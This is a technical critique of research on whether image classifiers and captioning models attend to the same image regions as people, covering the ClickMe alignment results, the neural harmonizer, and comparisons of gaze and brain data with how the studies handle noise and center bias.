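The study's best-known conclusion is that networks have become less like people as they have become more accurate. ConvNeXt classified 85.8 percent of images correctly but scored only 22 percent on alignment. BagNet33 had the same alignment score with an accuracy of 63 percent. DenseNet121, which had the highest alignment score, falls between them in accuracy.

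Fel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a Pareto frontier, which connects the networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and alignment. Such a frontier always slopes downward, because any network that was better on both measures would replace the ones it beat. If accuracy and alignment were unrelated across 84 networks, the frontier would still contain about five networks on average, running from the most aligned to the most accurate. The most accurate network would have only a 1 in 84 chance of being the most aligned. One would therefore expect a decline from DenseNet121 to ConvNeXt even without a trade-off.

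A fairer test would use an accuracy threshold chosen in advance and correlate accuracy with alignment among all networks above it. It should also group related networks, since versions of one design are not independent observations.

Gradient noise is a second possible explanation. Without this noise, DenseNet121 and ConvNeXt might agree with people equally well. Noise with the same variance as the signal in DenseNet121, and five times the signal's variance in ConvNeXt, would be enough to lower their scores to 38 and 22 percent.

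A difference of that size is plausible. In the faithfulness tests by Muzellec and colleagues, ConvNeXt's plain gradient maps did about as well as random maps, while ResNet-50's did much better. If ConvNeXt's gradient maps are such a poor guide to what drives its output, their low agreement with human maps is weak evidence of whether ConvNeXt uses the same features as people.

One could correct for noise in the model's map in the same way as for noise in the human map. The researcher would add slight random noise to an image twice, compute a gradient map for each copy, and correlate the two maps to get a reliability $R_P$. With $R_Q$ for the human map's reliability, the corrected correlation is

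$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{R_P\,R_Q}}$$

This removes only the grain that changes when the image changes slightly. A checkerboard pattern produced by the network's architecture would count as signal if it stayed in place.

Fel and colleagues tested whether scale matters by shrinking the maps by factors of 4 and 16. They found the same trade-off both times and concluded that simple smoothing does not remove it. If shrinking by 16 means averaging blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, it divides the variance of independent pixel noise by 256, and the remaining noise could hardly produce the difference between DenseNet121 and ConvNeXt. Keeping every sixteenth pixel without averaging would leave the noise unchanged. The test is fairly strong evidence against pixel noise as the whole explanation, but it does not rule out coarser noise or gradients that describe some networks poorly. The downward frontier would also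 appear at every scale, whatever the cause.

#### The same transformer under another attribution method

A result in the study's appendix suggests the choice of attribution method matters more. Fel and colleagues also made maps for the ViT with attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers into one map. The correlation between the rollout maps and ClickMe maps was 0.393 for the ordinary ViT and 0.38 for the one trained on human maps.

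If the rollout scores are plain correlations, the ordinary ViT's 0.393 is twice its gradient score of 0.19 and well above DenseNet121's 0.25. If the team had already divided them by 0.66, the ViT about ties with DenseNet121. Either way, the ViT matches or passes the top network, which it trailed by ten percentage points when scored by gradients. The comparison isn't quite fair, because DenseNet121 has no attention weights to roll out, and smoothness or center bias may account for some of the rollout maps' score. But it shows that a network's rank depends partly on the attribution method.

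#### Evidence from other experiments

Fel and colleagues found a similar pattern with two other sources of human data. The first was Clicktionary, an earlier game in which one person revealed parts of a picture and another person, not a network, tried to recognize it. It covers only 200 images, half of animals and half of vehicles, but its maps are more reliable than ClickMe's. Among networks not trained on human maps, alignment with Clicktionary and alignment with ClickMe had a correlation of 0.77.

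This agreement shows that the result does not depend on one set of human maps. It does not rule out an effect of gradient noise, because the team used the same kind of network map in both comparisons, and a network with grainy gradients would score low on both.

The second source was an experiment that did not need attribution maps from the networks. The team recruited 199 people, showed them pictures for 400 milliseconds each and asked whether each one contained an animal. Each picture showed between 1 and 100 percent of the pixels that Clicktionary players had marked, against a scrambled background. The team plotted people's and networks' accuracy against the amount revealed and measured how closely the curves matched.

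The design also removed differences in position, because the revealed region was always in the middle of the frame. More accurate networks again tended to do worse along the frontier. The most human-like ordinary network was BagNet33, which classifies a picture by adding up evidence from small patches, without regard to how they fit together. People are unlikely to recognize animals that way, so a network can produce a human-like curve without using a human-like strategy.

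Networks' scores on this experiment correlated at 0.51 with their ClickMe alignment but only at 0.21 with their Clicktionary alignment, and the second correlation was not significant. This is surprising because the experiment used the Clicktionary images and maps. If gradient alignment measured how networks use the features people consider important, one would expect the Clicktionary correlation to be stronger. The experiment is still the better defense against the objection about noise, since noisy gradients cannot affect it.

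Fel and colleagues also suggest that the center bias in ClickMe maps comes from where photographers place objects, not from a habit of the players. That seems likely, given how varied the individual maps are. But the bias could still distort the ranking, because objects in the middle would raise the score of a network whose gradients fade toward the border. Comparing networks by matched score minus mismatched score would remove this advantage.

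#### Training a network on human maps

The team's remedy for poor alignment was the neural harmonizer, which adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_1\sum_i\big\|\,z(\mathcal P_i(g))^+-z(\mathcal P_i(\phi))^+\big\|_2+\lambda_2\sum_k\theta_k^2$$

$g$ is the network's gradient map and $\phi$ is the ClickMe map. $\mathcal P_i$ blurs and shrinks a map to level $i$ in a series of increasingly coarse versions, $z$ rescales it to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the plus sign keeps only positive values. The last term penalizes large weights $\theta_k$. Images without a ClickMe map add no alignment penalty.

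The harmonizer raised the ViT's similarity score from 28.7 to 72.6 percent on validation images and improved its classification accuracy by 4 percent. A network can partly lower the harmonizer's penalty by learning smoother gradients and the average human map, so some of the rise may not come from a change in which features it uses. But the average map scored below 38 percent, so a fixed pattern cannot produce 72.6 percent, and the trained ViT must also agree with people about individual images.

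Training a second copy of the model on ClickMe maps from the wrong images would show how much of the gain comes from smoother gradients and a shared bias toward the image center. The experiment with partly revealed pictures also gives evidence of a real change, because the trained ViT's curve became more like the human curve even though the training penalty did not include those curves.

#### Studies since 2022

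*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) repeated the ClickMe comparison with hundreds of networks, this time with smoothed gradients. The peak moved to an adversarially trained ResNet-50, meaning one trained on images with tiny changes designed to mislead it. More accurate networks again fell below the peak.

The 2022 study also included adversarially trained networks, but DenseNet121 scored highest. The two studies used different collections of networks, so smoothing may not be the reason for the change. Still, adversarial training penalizes sensitivity to small pixel changes and tends to produce cleaner gradients. The top-scoring network may use more human-like features, or its gradients may just describe it better. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) similarly found that networks with a strict limit on how fast the output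 can change with the input gave explanations closer to human reasoning.

In the 2025 paper, Linsley and colleagues say that the adversarially trained network captured about 50 percent of the variance in human maps. Taken literally, that means a correlation of √0.5 ≈ 0.71, higher than the 0.48 of the ViT trained on human maps. If they meant 50 percent on the 2022 scale, the correlation is 0.33 and the share of variance is 11 percent. The lower correlation seems more plausible.

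Their best evidence for a decline comes from results they collected on how well networks predict the activity of neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects. Predictions improved as networks became more accurate, up to about 70 percent on ImageNet, and then got worse. EVA-02, a network from 2023 with better-than-human accuracy, did no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019. These comparisons do not use attribution maps, so neither gradient noise nor center bias in click maps can explain the decline. However, the trend lines for one of the two sets of recordings follow the frontier, which would slope downward in any case.

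Chang Ortega and colleagues trained 11 networks of the same design to avoid differences between architectures. A coefficient α sets the balance between learning to classify images (α = 0) and learning to model what images look like (α = 1). On ClickMe and five other benchmarks, the most human-like network always had an intermediate α.

Finding the highest score at an intermediate α on all six benchmarks is weaker evidence than it seems. If all 11 networks were equally human-like and chance decided which one scored highest, the winner would have an intermediate α with probability 9/11 on each benchmark, and with probability (9/11)⁶ = 0.30 on all six if the benchmarks were independent. A smooth rise and fall in scores across α that recurs when the networks are retrained would be much stronger evidence.

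Using one architecture also does not keep gradient noise constant. Learning to model images involves following the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input, so it may reduce noise in the same gradients that the ClickMe comparison uses. The networks work on compressed images, and Chang Ortega and colleagues convert each attribution back to pixels through an autoencoder's decoder. All 11 networks share this decoder, but it may smooth the maps, so the scores are not comparable with those from 2022. By the 2022 figures, the best possible map would score 0.89/0.66 = 1.35 on their scale, not 1.

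The later work makes a decline in alignment more plausible but does not establish it for attribution maps. The ClickMe scores do support the claims that many networks agree with people about image content and that even the best ordinary network scores far below the ceiling by this method.

### Captioning models and gaze

Christian and colleagues designed their comparison to isolate the effect of architecture. They combined two image encoders, a convolutional neural network (CNN) and a vision transformer (ViT), with two caption decoders, an LSTM and a Transformer. They trained all four models on the same captions, then compared the models' attention with the gaze of 49 people looking at 200 photographs, each with at least one person in it. In the Describe task, 22 people described the whole scene. In the Social task, the other 27 each picked one person in the photograph and described where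 that person was directing their attention.

The table shows each map's score as a percentage of the agreement between two viewers, before and after the team removed the center pattern by partial correlation. They used the average gaze map from the other 199 images as the center pattern, and recomputed the agreement between viewers in the same way.

| Map | Describe | Describe, center removed | Social | Social, center removed |
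|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-LSTM | 89 | 54 | 89 | 68 |
| ViT-LSTM | 83 | 63 | 81 | 66 |
| CNN-Transformer | 61 | 48 | 74 | 54 |
| ViT-Transformer | 48 | 36 | 57 | 52 |
| Average gaze map | 94 | −3 | 74 | −2 |
| GBVS | 92 | 21 | 76 | 20 |
| Edge detector | 80 | 66 | 67 | 53 |
| Spectral residual | 77 | 72 | 68 | 60 |
| Outlines of people | 80 | 72 | 98 | 92 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 94 | 89 | 86 | 78 |

Spectral residual is an older saliency model that marks the parts of a picture that depart from typical image statistics.

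#### How close is 89 percent?

In the Describe task, the agreement between two viewers is 0.248, so the best possible map would score √0.248 ≈ 0.50. The CNN-LSTM's correlation of 0.222 is 45 percent of that maximum, though it is 89 percent of the agreement between viewers. In the Social task, the CNN-LSTM reaches 46 percent of the maximum. When the center pattern is removed, these shares of the maximum fall to 24 percent for Describe and 33 percent for Social.

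The published 89 percent correctly measures how well the model predicts one viewer's gaze compared with how well another viewer does. It doesn't mean that the model has captured 89 percent of what can be predicted, though calling the agreement between viewers an upper bound can suggest otherwise. The outline map, which simply marks every person in the photograph, reached 98 percent in the Social task even though it contains no information about which person a viewer would choose or what that person was attending to.

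The Social task closely resembles the example with two people in a photograph. Viewers chose different people, so a map that covers everyone can score higher than one that concentrates on a single person, even if the concentrated map is closer to what an individual viewer does. Christian and colleagues also caution that people explore a new image to find out what is in it, while a model processes all 196 patches at once, so a diffuse map may score well because it covers those exploratory fixations.

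#### How a nearly uniform map scores well

To measure how diffuse the attention was, the team computed the entropy of each map and divided it by the maximum. With $a_i$ for the attention on patch $i$,

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log 196}\sum_{i=1}^{196}a_i\log a_i$$

$H$ is 1 for uniform attention and 0 when all attention is on one patch. It was 0.617 for gaze in the Describe task and 0.552 in the Social task, but about 0.999 for both LSTM models. The Transformer models fell in between, at 0.855 to 0.946. For a nearly uniform map, $1-H$ is roughly the squared relative spread of the weights divided by $2\log 196$, so a value of 0.999 means the weights typically differ from their average by only about 10 percent.

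Rank correlation does not measure this flatness. The table below gives an example with four patches, where people's attention is 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. Similarity is calculated by taking the smaller of the human and model values at each patch and adding them up.

| Model | Attention on the four patches | Spearman | Pearson | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.259, 0.249, 0.247, 0.245 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
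| Sharp | 0.20, 0.70, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

The flat model's attribution is nearly uniform across patches, but it ranks them in the right order. The sharp model's attribution is exactly as concentrated as the human map, but its top two patches are swapped, and it does worse than the flat model on all three scores.

Christian and colleagues checked their result with five other scores, and the LSTM model beat the Transformer model with the same encoder in all 20 comparisons. However, four of the five scores don't penalize a flat map. Pearson correlation and NSS don't change when all the differences in a map shrink by the same factor, and both versions of AUC depend only on the order of the pixels. The similarity score does penalize a flat map, but it also penalizes a sharp map for being in the wrong place. The five scores therefore confirm that the LSTM models put the patches in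 a more human-like order. Information gain without a fitted nonlinearity would be a better test of whether they distribute attention as people do.

#### Which rankings hold up

The LSTM models' advantage could also come from smoother maps. To test this, Christian and colleagues blurred each model's maps at eleven widths, from 0 to 64 pixels on a 256-pixel map, and chose the best width using images other than the ones they scored. Blurring raised the scores by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models in either task.

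The gap between the CNN-LSTM and the CNN-Transformer shrank from 15 points to 7 in the Social task and from 29 to 18 in the Describe task. With the ViT encoder, the gap between the LSTM and the Transformer grew slightly in both tasks. Smoothness therefore explains part of the LSTM's advantage with the CNN encoder, but none of it with the ViT encoder.

Center bias explains more of the LSTM models' advantage. Their maps correlated at 0.55 and 0.41 with the average gaze map, compared with 0.35 and 0.21 for the Transformer models. After the center pattern was removed, the LSTM model still scored higher in all four comparisons with the same encoder and task. Three of these differences were significant. The fourth, for the CNN encoder in the Describe task, fell from 28 points to 6 (p = 0.055).

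The ranking of encoders holds up less well. The CNN's raw scores were 6 to 17 points higher than the ViT's across both decoders and both tasks. With an LSTM decoder, removing the center pattern shrinks the CNN's lead to 2 points in the Social task and puts the ViT ahead by 9 in the Describe task.

A mixed model fitted to 38,956 scores gave a z value of −107 for the decoder effect. That model accounts for differences between viewers but not for how the difference between decoders varies from image to image. The team's tests on 200 image averages account for this variation. Their effect sizes, from 0.70 to 1.18 standard deviations, correspond to t values of about 10 to 17, which is still overwhelming evidence of a decoder effect for these models on similar images.

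But the comparison includes only one trained model of each type, so the p-values do not measure how much the result would vary with retraining. The decoders also differ in depth and number of parameters, as Christian and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence supports ranking these four trained models, but not yet LSTMs and Transformers in general.

#### Agreement about image content

All four models predicted gaze beyond the average gaze map (p < 0.001), so they agree with people about image content. The remaining question is how much of this agreement requires a model that has learned to write captions.

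In the Describe task, the center-biased saliency model GBVS did not differ significantly from the CNN-LSTM (p = 0.09). When the center pattern is removed, GBVS drops to 21 percent, while the CNN-LSTM drops only to 54 percent. This supports the team's view that the captioning model has information GBVS lacks.

The simpler baselines are a greater challenge. With the center pattern removed, the edge detector scored 66 percent in the Describe task and spectral residual scored 72 percent. All four captioning models scored lower. In the Social task, both LSTM models scored higher than either baseline. The team blurred the saliency models and the edge detector at their best widths but did not blur the captioning models, so a fair comparison might bring the Describe scores closer together. Removing both the center pattern and the edges from the models' maps would show whether the captioning models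 add anything beyond edges in that task.

Removing the center pattern also changes the comparison with Molmo, which has 7 billion parameters. On raw scores, the much smaller CNN-LSTM did about as well as Molmo. With the center pattern removed, Molmo led by 10 points in the Social task and 35 in the Describe task. Molmo's maps follow edges more closely than those of any other model in the study, so the comparison should also control for edges.

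#### Change between tasks

Christian and colleagues found that the LSTM models adapted less to the task than people did. They correlated each model's Social and Describe maps of the same image and got 0.745 for the CNN-LSTM and 0.767 for the ViT-LSTM, compared with 0.658 for people's average maps. The Transformer models' maps changed far more between tasks, with correlations of 0.344 and 0.349.

However, noise lowers the human figure and not the models'. With 27 viewers in one task and 22 in the other, the Spearman–Brown formula for larger groups gives reliabilities of 0.91 and 0.88 for the two average maps. Correcting for noise raises the human correlation to

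$$\frac{0.658}{\sqrt{0.91\times0.88}}\approx0.74$$

This is almost the same as the CNN-LSTM's 0.745. By this estimate, the LSTM models changed their attention between tasks about as much as people did, and the Transformer models changed theirs more.

Models' and people's maps could change by similar amounts between tasks but in different ways. To test whether the changes match, one could subtract each model's Describe map from its Social map, do the same for people, and correlate the two differences. The subtraction would also cancel any center bias that stays the same in both tasks.

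#### Predicting brain activity

The decoder's importance also depends on the human data. Christian and colleagues used the same attention maps to predict brain scans of eight other people viewing photographs. They compared each prediction with a mismatched-image null, made by shuffling the image labels.

Here the encoder mattered and the decoder had no overall effect (p = 0.86). With a CNN encoder, the Transformer predicted brain activity better than the LSTM, the reverse of the gaze result. The difference may come from the task, since the scanned viewers kept their eyes on the middle of the picture and judged whether they had seen it before. Even so, a claim that one decoder is more human-like needs to specify which human measurement it rests on.
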